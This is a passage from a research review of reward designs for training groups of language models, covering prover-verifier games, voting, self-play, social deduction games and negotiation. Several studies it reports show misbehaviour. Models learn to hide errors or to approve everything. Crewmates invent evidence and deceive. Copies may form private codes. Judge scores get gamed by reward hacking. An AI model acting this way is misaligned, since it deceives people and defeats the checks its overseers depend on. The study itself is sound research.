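| Wrong, with a hidden error | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Wrong, with an obvious error | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The helpful prover gains nothing from a persuasive wrong answer, but unlike debate, this method needs an answer key to decide which solutions are correct. The verifier learns from both provers' solutions, so each trick the sneaky prover finds becomes a training example of what to reject. Kirchner and colleagues analyze a game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the provers then respond as well as possible. They prove that the game is stable exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and no wrong solution can fool it. The proof assumes that the provers could produce any solution, so it does not guarantee that real training will produce such a verifier.

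In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although only a small model had checked them in training. They got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which became more subtle. A prover trained on correctness alone solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its work harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a "legibility tax".

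Guan and Hou tried a newer game, prover-estimator debate, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability p of being true. The prover then picks the one where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and the process repeats until a stronger model can settle the remaining claim. The estimator's reward for each claim is:

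−(y − p)²

where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Giving a false claim a probability of 0.9 costs 0.81, while giving it 0.5 costs only 0.25. An estimator that doesn't know where a flaw lies can therefore lower its probabilities without having to find it. The prover earns reward for exposing bad estimates and for breakdowns that lead to the right answer, so in theory it should do best by making correct claims.

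The training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's ideal players and what gradual training can learn, and say the models' small size does not fully explain the failure. But their models had only 1 billion weights, and they updated the prover at most about 20 times, once every five rounds. Larger models and longer training might still do better.

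## The case for letting agents reward each other

Answer keys cost money to produce, and people cannot reliably write them for problems they cannot reliably solve. A separate judge can replace the key only if it is good enough to trust. Some researchers argue that a group of agents needs neither, because the agents produce evidence about quality as they work. They agree or disagree on answers, find flaws in each other's proposals, set each other problems and persuade each other to change their answers. A developer can turn any of these into a reward.

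Agents that reward each other may reward mistakes they all share. Some of the methods below have an outside check against this, such as a program that solves the problem independently. Others depend entirely on what the models have already learned.

### Rewards for agreement

A vote can stand in for an answer key because models that work separately are more likely to agree on a right answer than on the same wrong one. Suppose three models are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two are right is:

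0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If each model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35.2%, so training on the vote would usually reinforce a wrong answer. The vote is right more often when the models rarely give the same wrong answer, as with numerical problems. If they never do, and a random draw settles ties, the vote is right 49.6% of the time.

Correlated errors remove the benefit. If three copies are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their combined answer is also right 60% of the time.

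Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, therefore used four models from different developers. Their method, RLCCF, has every model answer a question many times and pools the answers:

votes for an answer = sum over the models of (self-consistency × times the model gave that answer)

Self-consistency is the share of a model's answers that match its most common one. Suppose one model answers "12" nine times out of ten, while two others each answer "15" six times out of ten. The answer "15" gets more votes, 12 to 9, but "12" wins by 8.1 to 7.2 when each vote is weighted by its model's self-consistency. Every answer that matches the winner receives a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The weighting helps if confident models are usually right, as they were on the mathematics problems that Yuan and colleagues checked, but it gives more influence to a model that is confidently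 wrong.

Training with RLCCF on 700 problems without answers raised the four models' average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 30.8% to 36.1%. TTRL, which trains each model on its own majority vote, raised it almost as much, to 35.2%. The difference was larger when all four models voted together. Their joint accuracy rose from 48.7% to 50.9% with RLCCF but fell to 48.1% with TTRL.

### Learning from a partner's vote

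In RLCCF, a model's own answers still count towards the vote that rewards it. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) excludes them. Two models with separate weights each answer a question 12 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer. With three models, each learns from the next in a ring.

Yang and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which an answer is either right or wrong. A model trained on its own vote ends up always right if its starting chance of being right is above 50%, and always wrong if it is below. Two models that train each other both end up right if their starting chances add up to more than 100%. For example, a model that starts at 20% would end up always wrong if trained on its own vote, but ends up right if it trains with a model that starts at 90%.

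The same result shows how a partner can do harm. If the models start at 80% and 10%, the total is below 100% and both end up wrong, although the stronger model would have been right alone. Pairing models helps only if the first kind of question is more common than the second.

In practice it was. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size, using mathematics problems without answers. The table gives average scores on seven tests of mathematics, code and science:

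| Model | Before training | Own vote (TTRL) | Partner's vote (Co-RL) | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

The gains over the untrained models range from 3.0 to 7.9 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, training with the answer key gave higher scores on all three mathematics tests, and Co-RL's lead came mostly from one science test, so the results don't show that a partner's vote is a better reward than the answer key. These Co-RL runs also had help from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which reworded the questions for one member of each pair.

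Rewording the questions was one of several ways to make the partners' mistakes less alike. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29–31% of problems in pairs from different families, compared with 19–25% in pairs of identical models. By the end of training, the partners' majority answers agreed 79.8% of the time in same-family pairs, 68.4% in mixed pairs and 60.4% in mixed pairs with reworded questions. Across twelve runs, the correlation between disagreement and gains over TTRL was 0.88. Disagreement alone can't explain the gains, because a partner that answered at random would disagree constantly but provide no useful training signal.

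A weaker partner can still be useful. Qwen2.5 7B reached 57.4 when it trained alongside the 3B model, but 55.8 when the 3B model was a fixed teacher. The partner's vote also kept training stable. Late in training, the models that learned from their own votes (TTRL) collapsed, and Co-RL finished about 22 points ahead on MATH-500. The gaps in the table are much smaller, probably because its TTRL scores were measured before the collapse.

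Nothing outside the models checks these rewards. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) points out that a vote also discards a correct answer when only a minority gives it. Its alternative, for a single model, also considers how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model was. This improved on untrained models by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for an ordinary vote. Both methods need answers short enough for a program to compare, which rules out essays and most computer programs.

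### Rewards for surviving criticism

Discussion can produce a reward even when no two answers are alike. In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had agents propose solutions, criticise them and score the exchange. The system picks an agent at random for each step, so every agent learns all three jobs. The scorer reads a solution and its critique and gives a score from 1 to 3:

solution's reward = (score − 1) ÷ 2  critique's reward = 1 − solution's reward

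| Score | What it means | Solution earns | Critique earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is right and the critique is wrong or unhelpful | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The solution is mostly right but the critique found small flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The critique found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The scorer gets no reward for favoring either agent and loses 1 if a program cannot read its score. The scale has no score for a wrong solution whose mistake the critic missed. A scorer that also misses the mistake will probably give that solution a 3.

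The payoffs in CoMAS resemble those in the debate experiments of the previous section, but the scorer is one of the agents in training, whereas the debate judge's weights never changed. CoMAS also lacks the fixed check that limits the agents' opinions in SEPO.

Xue and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 problems. For comparison, they adapted MAPoRL, the debate training described earlier, to use a fixed check instead of its verifier model. These are average scores over seven tests:

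| How the agents worked in the test | Untrained | Fixed check | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 54.2 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Debate | 56.5 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| AutoGen, a framework for agent conversations | 33.5 | 34.9 | 43.3 |

The agents did at least as well without an answer key as with one. Training raised scores by almost 10 points in AutoGen, but untrained agents did so badly there that the trained team still scored below one untrained agent working alone. In the other two settings, the gains were under 2 points.

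Xue and colleagues also report that rewards stayed near 0.5 during training and take this as a sign of stability. But the rewards for each solution and its critique always add up to 1, so the average would be about 0.5 whether or not the agents were improving.

Ablation experiments provide better evidence for the design. When Xue and colleagues removed the scorer, critics voted directly on solutions and earned rewards for agreeing with each other. The agents learned to approve everything, and rewards climbed towards the maximum. When they removed the critics instead, the agents became increasingly strict judges. After training, both versions performed worse than the untrained model.

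An earlier method offers a remedy for the first failure. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) subtracts a penalty for blind agreement:

reward = agreement on the same case − ξ × agreement between randomly mismatched cases

The weight ξ sets the size of the penalty. Two agents that approve every solution agree as often when their verdicts come from different problems as when they come from the same one, so with ξ = 1 they earn nothing. Agents that approve the same solutions and reject the same ones still earn a reward. The penalty does not help if agents make the same mistakes on the same problems.

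In a later comparison with the same starting model, Yang and colleagues report averages of 63.0% for Co-RL and 58.9% for CoMAS. Agreement may therefore be the better signal when answers are easy to compare, and discussion may be more useful when they are not.

### Rewards for setting good problems

The methods so far need a supply of questions. In another approach, one model writes problems for a second model to solve. The problem-setter should earn little for problems that are too easy or impossible, because neither kind teaches the solver anything. If the solver gets a problem right half the time, a group of eight attempts will almost always contain both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. At a 95% success rate, only about a third of groups will contain both.

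R-Zero, a method that *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes and extends, pays the problem-setter according to this formula:

setter's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the probability of the solver's most common answer. The setter earns 1 if p is 50%, 0.5 if it is 75% and 0 if the solver always gives the same answer. The reward uses no answer key, so p measures how consistently the solver answers, not how often it is right. A badly worded question can make its answers vary as much as a difficult one can. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes a related criticism, that a solver's confusion does not show whether a problem would teach it to use tools.

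Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, added a judge to filter out bad questions. One model plays the proposer, solver and judge, and training updates all three roles together. The rewards are:

proposer's reward = ⅓ × question quality + ⅓ × (1 − solver's average score) + ⅓ × format

solver's reward = ½ × judge's score + ½ × format

The format terms check that the output has the right tags. Unlike in R-Zero's formula, the proposer's reward keeps rising as the solver fails more often. With correct formatting, the proposer earns 0.8 for a question that has a quality score of 0.9 and on which the solver averages 0.5. It earns 0.83 for a muddled question that has a quality score of 0.6 and on which the solver averages 0.1. A filter keeps questions with quality scores below 0.7 out of the solver's training, but the proposer is still rewarded for writing them.

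The judge's only reward is for correct formatting, so nothing directly trains it to be accurate. Chen and colleagues still report an average improvement of 4.54% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model improved on nearly every type of test, even when it started with just 16 questions it had written itself.

Other methods bring in an outside check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets and solves coding tasks, and a Python interpreter runs the code. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does something similar for optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule:

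proposer's reward = validity × correctness × structure

A standard optimisation program finds the best value, and the correctness term checks that the proposer's own code reproduces it. The structure term rewards problems that are informative for the solver at its current level. Because the terms are multiplied, an invalid problem gets no reward however interesting it looks, whereas in Multi-Agent Evolve difficulty can make up for poor quality. The structure term worked better than a reward based on how often the solver succeeded.

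A valid problem of the right difficulty may still teach the wrong thing. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore compares the change each new problem would make to the solver's weights with the change a set of reference problems would make. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the coding experiments, the reference problems came with known solutions, so the reward depended on a small answer key even though the model wrote its own training problems.

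All this increases the compute needed for training, because most such methods run the solver several times on every candidate problem. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces those runs with a small predictor that uses the problem-setter's internal activity to estimate how useful each problem would be. The problem-setter could then learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

### One model that organises, works and judges

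Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, extended the idea to open-ended research, where a task may take hours and have no single right answer. Their method, MASS, uses one model in every role:

1. The model writes a plan for a team, which lists each sub-agent's job, the order of the calls and what each sub-agent must report back.
2. Copies of the model carry out the plan. The model compares the result with the best one so far and revises the plan.
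3. Copies attempt each task 18 times under the best plan, and the model compares the results in pairs.
4. The model trains on the 15 attempts it ranked highest for each task, with the plan removed from the prompt. The cycle then starts again.

This is imitation and not reinforcement learning. The model's preferences decide which attempts it learns from, but they do not become a reward.

Lee and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Two stronger models that had no part in the training, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the trained model's work with the original's on three other tasks. They preferred the trained model's work in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Agreement between the model's own verdicts and theirs rose from 73% to 93%. The model's score on a public test of scientific programming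 rose from about 29% to 32%, while its score on a test of command-line work fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a change within the margin of error.

The model also learned to delegate. Given only the task, it successfully called a sub-agent in 1 of 110 attempts before training and in 87 after two cycles. A developer can therefore write delegation into the plans and train the model on the results to avoid serial collapse, which Moonshot tackled with temporary bonuses.

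Lee and colleagues found that the search for good plans sped up less when GPT-5.5 replaced only the evaluator than when it also wrote the plans. This result is about how quickly the loop improves, and it does not show that the model would notice an error that all its copies make.

### Rewards for changing another agent's mind

An agent can also earn a reward for its effect on the others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a reward for small game-playing networks, before language models were common. It compares what a teammate is likely to do after an agent's action with what the teammate would do on average over the actions the agent might have taken:

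influence = sum over the other agents of D[ p(their action | this agent's action) ‖ p(their action) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a teammate normally goes left half the time but goes left 90% of the time after a signal, the influence is about 0.37. The influence is 0 if the signal doesn't change the teammate's probabilities.

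In one game, players collect apples but can see only part of the map. An agent trained with the influence reward learned to move only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether an apple was nearby. Groups with this reward collected more in total than groups without it.

The formula rewards any change in behaviour, including a harmful one. Jaques and colleagues argue that this matters less for messages, because listeners are free to ignore them. A listener that learns only from the game's reward should stop responding to messages that do not help it. The listeners' rewards then act as the outside check, although a speaker might still mislead listeners until they learn to ignore it.

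Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the influence a direction. Their agents play a version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter who is killing them. After each message, the game asks every living crewmate whom it would vote out. The speaker's reward is:

reward = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

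B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. If three crewmates assign 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 after it, B rises from 0.75 to 1.4 and the speaker earns the difference, 0.65. A message that shifts suspicion to an innocent player earns a negative reward. This method credits each message separately without rerunning the conversation, which C3 has to do, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't measure what another message would have achieved.

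The speaking reward has a firm outside check because the game's setup determines who the imposter is. Sarkar and colleagues also used the imposter's identity to train listening, by making each crewmate more likely to name the true imposter when asked. Crewmates trained for both speaking and listening won about twice as often as those trained only on the game's result. Most of that gain came from the listening training, and the speaking reward added fairly little because the crewmates already shared useful suspicions without it.

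Rewarding crewmates for leading others to the right answer did not prevent every bad habit. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes agreed to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which worked only until the imposter figured it out. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed. The reward also depends on whether listeners reach the right conclusion, not on whether the message is true, and crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter.

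## The case for rewards from opponents and simulated worlds

The rules of a game can supply a reward when there is no answer key or reliable judge. Players can argue, bluff and bargain in any words they like, and a program can still work out who won. Similarly, in a simulated market, a program can compute a seller's profit regardless of what the seller said to earn it.

Games also solve the problem of finding tasks of the right difficulty. A model learns little from an opponent that it always beats or always loses to. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the model, so the two stay about equally strong as the model improves.

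However, under the rules, the reward depends only on the result. A model gets the same reward whether it wins by luck, skill, a trick that works in one game, or reasoning that would help elsewhere. Most disagreement about these rewards is over how much a model learns that is useful outside the game or against a different opponent.

### Playing against a copy

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a three-card version of poker), and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade goods that they value differently. One model plays both sides in alternating turns, and the prompt tells it which side it is on. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw, so the games are zero-sum.

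Many games favour one side. If the player who moves first in a game without draws wins 60% of the time, that player's expected reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, and the second player's is −0.2. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each role in each game, a running average that they update after every game:

new baseline = α × old baseline + (1 − α) × latest reward

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline for that role:

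| | Baseline | Advantage after a win | Advantage after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Second player | −0.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 |

A win from the weaker position therefore counts for more. A single baseline for both players would not help, because their rewards always average to zero.

Role baselines matter most in lopsided games. In the 60% example, they reduce the average squared advantage, a rough measure of training noise, from 1 to 0.96. If the first player won 90% of the time, they would reduce it to 0.36.

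In *SPIRAL*, when the model trained without these baselines, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the model kept reasoning at length and its score rose from 40% to 47%.

### Does skill at games carry over?

*SPIRAL*'s most surprising result is that playing these games improved models at mathematics and science questions. The table gives average scores on eight tests. For comparison, the middle column gives the scores of models that imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3 32B.

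| Model | Before training | Imitating a larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker 8B Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues argue that games teach general habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. A poker player, for example, has to consider each case separately and work out the expected value, or average payoff, of each choice. GPT-4.1 labelled the models' reasoning late in training. By its labels, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

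Part of the gain might come from practice at reasoning step by step and then answering in the required form, which training on other tasks could also provide. The first three models are "base" models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models that already had such training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn Poker alone also raised Qwen3 4B Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together.

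*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later reran the official SPIRAL code with Qwen3 4B Base and found a smaller benefit. Scores rose from 65.8% to 71.0% on MATH500 and from 24.3% to 42.3% on Minerva Math, but stayed at 10% on AIME24 and fell from 50% to 45% on AMC23. The average gain over the same eight tests was about 4.4 points, less than half the original 10.5.

Feng and colleagues blame the reward for not distinguishing reasoning that works elsewhere from game-specific rules such as "King beats Queen". They had GPT-4 score the reasoning and changed the advantage to:

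advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts over the game. A win with a game advantage of 0.8, fairly general reasoning (φ = 0.5) and clear development (ψ = 1) gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Training with this reward raised the average on the eight tests to about 43%, compared with 37.5% for the rerun of SPIRAL.

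Oddly, if ψ is 0, the formula gives the full penalty to a losing player who reasons in general terms and no penalty to one who relies on a game-specific trick. The method also requires a judge, which game rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, also question whether self-play is what helps. They first trained models to imitate Qwen3 32B playing against itself, then continued with self-play. With the three SPIRAL games, imitation raised Qwen3 4B Base's score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 60.6%, and self-play added only 1.9 points. In three other models, self-play on those games added between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games gave a similar score, 60.8%.

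This suggests that a developer with access to a stronger model can get most of the benefit of self-play more cheaply by imitating that model. It doesn't prove that self-play is useless without prior imitation, since imitation may already have taught most of what self-play would have. It also conflicts with the SPIRAL table, where imitating the same larger model helped less than self-play did.

More games seem to help. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games and kept a game only if a second model, using only the written rules, wrote a program that gave the same results. The average score rose from 59.1% with 4 families of games to 63.5% with 23 families, with the amount of imitation data held fixed.

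Role baselines become unreliable with hundreds of game variants, because each variant comes up only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates of a player's expected reward:

baseline = (n × average of the other games in this batch + κ × prediction) ÷ (n + κ)

The average covers n other plays of the same game from the same side, and the prediction comes from earlier results in games with similar rules and board sizes. With n = 4 and κ = 4, the two count equally, so an average of +0.5 and a prediction of +0.1 give a baseline of +0.3. The full method also adjusts for how good the player's position is at each move. On the enlarged set of games, it raised Qwen3 4B Base from 62.5% to 64.9%, compared with 62.7% with ordinary role baselines.

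### Adding a game in which players cooperate

In a zero-sum game, neither player has a reason to help the other. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a small version of the card game Hanabi to its two zero-sum training games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they give each other hints. Both players get +1 whenever either plays a correct card.

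Yuan and colleagues credit each turn with all the rewards from that turn onwards, then subtract the average for the player's role. If a Hanabi pair plays correct cards on turns 2 and 5, then before the subtraction turns 1 and 2 have a credit of 2, turns 3 to 5 have a credit of 1, and later turns have 0. A hint can therefore earn credit for the correct play it makes possible, but a useless move just before a correct play earns credit too. Separate averages for each role mattered more in tic-tac-toe and poker than in Hanabi, where both players receive the same rewards.

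The model trained on all three games also improved at harder games it had not practised, by up to 28.7% in a larger version of poker. Yuan and colleagues then tested it on mathematics and science questions, alone and in two kinds of team. These are average scores over seven tests:

| Setting | Qwen3 4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
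| AutoGen, a cooperative team | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL did slightly worse than SPIRAL when the model worked alone but better in both teams, as one would expect if the games taught the model to work with others. In debates on difficult science questions, failures such as ignoring another agent's input also became less common.

It is less clear that cooperative games teach cooperation in particular. Yuan and colleagues report that models trained on Hanabi did well in the cooperative team. The model trained only on Hanabi averaged 81.5 there, but so did the model trained only on Kuhn Poker, a purely competitive game.

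### Social games with hidden teams

Two-player games leave out much of what makes group conversation difficult, such as working out whom to trust. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used games in which four to six players are split into two teams, one of them hidden. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves kill a villager each night, and the players discuss and vote out a suspect each day. One villager, the Seer, can secretly check one player per night. The reward depends on which team wins, with a penalty for moves that the program cannot read.

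In supervised fine-tuning, the model first imitated the winning players' turns from 292 games played by three stronger models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it took one seat in each game, while frozen copies of the fine-tuned model played its teammates and Gemma 3 27B played the opposing team. At each update, the model played each of 36 starting positions eight times, and GRPO compared the eight results from each position.

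These are the win rates of Qwen3 4B against Gemma 3 27B:

| Training | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 39% |
| None, but with a strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning contributed about equally on the trained games, but almost all the improvement on the held-out games came from reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B gained more on the held-out games from fine-tuning, which raised its win rate from 20% to 33%. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 37%.

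Fine-tuning mainly taught the 4B model to reveal less. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know a secret word that the others share, and the others must give clues without giving it away. The model gave the word away in 90% of its speeches before fine-tuning and 28% after.

Reinforcement learning then taught players to share information and vote together. Seers reported their findings in 63% of speeches, up from 35%, and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of Werewolves rounds, up from 35%. On the first day, the villagers all voted for a werewolf in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and won 36 of those 37. Players on the hidden team also became more likely to accuse people they knew were innocent. A later section covers whether competition teaches deception.

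Some of the coordination was crude. The share of speeches that nearly copied earlier ones rose from 19% to 43%. In one game, a Seer said it was suspicious that two players wanted to target Shirley, and the other villagers, including Shirley, repeated this word for word. They were right about the werewolf and won, so the reward reinforced the copying.

The held-out gains are also less dependable than the 54% suggests, because He and colleagues chose the point in training with the best held-out result. When they trained for another 60 updates, the win rate rose to 86% on the trained games but fell to 45% on the held-out ones. A second full run reached 81% on the trained games but finished at 38% on the held-out games, below the fine-tuned model. Ten further runs, which played half as many games per update, did better on the held-out games, averaging 46% and all finishing above the fine-tuned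 model.

A game can also supply rewards for skills that lead to winning. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* did this by rewarding messages that shifted suspicion towards the imposter. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewarded agents for reading and influencing other players, and measured the win rate separately. In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%.

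### Paying agents in deals and profit

A price gives a finer reward than a win or a loss. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a model learned to buy real products from a simulated seller. The buyer has a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. A completed deal earns the buyer:

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

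If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer a reward of (50 − 35) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.75. Failing to agree earns 0, and an offer above the budget earns −1. When the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, any deal would lose money, so the buyer's best choice is to walk away. A program stops the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer cannot profit from the seller's mistakes.

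Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, but sellers refused to agree and the number of deals fell. It then raised its opening offers until deals recovered, and later lowered them again while keeping the seller talking. For one $70 product, the untrained model opened at $50 and quickly went up to its whole budget of $56, while the trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

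Training raised the buyer's average reward on new products from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. When the seller was GPT-5.4, which was not used as a seller in training, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41. This was still more than twice GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer against the same seller.

A second experiment made the setting more like a small business. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a seller has one item, three possible buyers and seven messages to divide among them. The buyers have different secret budgets and cannot see each other's conversations. The reward for a sale is:

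reward = (price − cost) ÷ (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

The seller earns 0 for no sale and −1 for offering to sell at a loss or breaking the format rules. For an item that cost $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99, the untrained seller talked to only one of the three buyers and accepted $19.00, for a reward of 0.015. The trained seller tried all three, found the one with the most money and got $32.50, for a reward of 0.85.

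The seller first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals, and later to look for the richest buyer. Its average reward rose from −0.15 to 0.58, while GPT-5.1 earned 0.12. The trained seller made 99.5% of its sales to the buyer with the highest budget, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 contacted more buyers.

In a harder test with five buyers and less predictable budgets, the trained seller earned 0.54 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.40. But the trained seller completed 71% of possible sales, while GPT-5.1 completed 95%. The reward includes only the seller's profit, so when a sale fails, it reflects the seller's lost gain but not the buyer's. Training can therefore make an agent better at bargaining while reducing the total benefit from trade.

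Both studies trained one side of a negotiation against a counterpart that did not learn. Avalon-M1's training also included trading returns, but only as part of a large mix, so the results do not show what the model learned from them.

### Learning to beat only one opponent

An agent can raise its win rate by exploiting one opponent's habits. When *SPIRAL* trained a model against a fixed Gemini model instead of a copy of itself, the trained model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved less on reasoning tests than it did with self-play. The failure was clearer when Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert, because that model scored zero in every other type of game.

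The social games gave the opposite result. He and colleagues found that self-play did as well as training against Gemma for the first 40 updates, although the model had never played Gemma. But near update 90, self-play broke down and the model wrote until it reached its length limit. Training one seat against Gemma remained stable in all 12 runs. The difference may be due more to the difficulty of keeping self-play stable than to which opponent teaches better strategy.

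Training against Gemma still had a drawback, because the hidden team's gains did not carry over to Qwen3.8 27B, which was not in the training. The hidden team's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8. The majority team's gains carried over, with its win rate against Qwen3.8 rising from 41% to 57%. Fooling an opponent may depend more on that opponent's habits than finding the hidden players does.

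Another weakness of self-play is that strategies can cycle. If a model always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, its next version learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the last is no better than the first. A win rate against recent copies cannot show whether this is happening. Throughout training in *SPIRAL*, the model won 51–52% of games against its version from 16 updates earlier. Its average win rate across six games against an outside model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 19% to 59.5%, which is better evidence of progress.

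The usual remedy for both problems is to draw the opponent for each game from an opponent pool, which contains earlier versions of the model and other models. If the pool contains one player that always plays rock and one that always plays paper, then paper earns an average of +0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5. The reward therefore does not favor switching from paper to scissors just because the model's latest copy plays paper. If the pool contains all three strategies in equal numbers, no fixed choice has an advantage.

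A pool of opponents helps only if its members differ. The buyers in the harder test in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* came from three stages of a single training run, so they may have behaved alike in many ways. He et al. recommend training with a pool of opponents but did not try it.

Copies of a model that learn to cooperate with each other can also develop private conventions. Two Hanabi players might come to treat a hint about red cards as an instruction to play the oldest card, which would raise their score together but confuse any other partner. Yuan and colleagues scored Hanabi only with copies of the same model, so a private code would have looked like better cooperation. Testing the model with unfamiliar partners would show whether it relies on such a code, and training it with them would discourage one from forming.

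Freezing some teammates' weights can also help, as it did when the crewmates in *Among Us* agreed to vote out anyone who spoke. He et al. compared training one seat beside frozen teammates with training the whole team. Both methods won about 80% of the games used in training, but on held-out games whole-team training levelled off near 47%, while the best single-seat run reached 54%. But the trained model controlled every player on its team in the tests, so the results do not measure how well it would cooperate with teammates it didn't control.

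## Do rewards from models stay tied to the truth?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

Random errors in a judge's scores tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a biased judge overrates the same kind of answer every time, so training can raise the score by producing more answers of that kind.

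Some researchers conclude that only fixed checks stay reliable under heavy training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, argues that self-improving agents need "deterministic guardrails". On this view, a judge model's score and the true quality rise together at first, then the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

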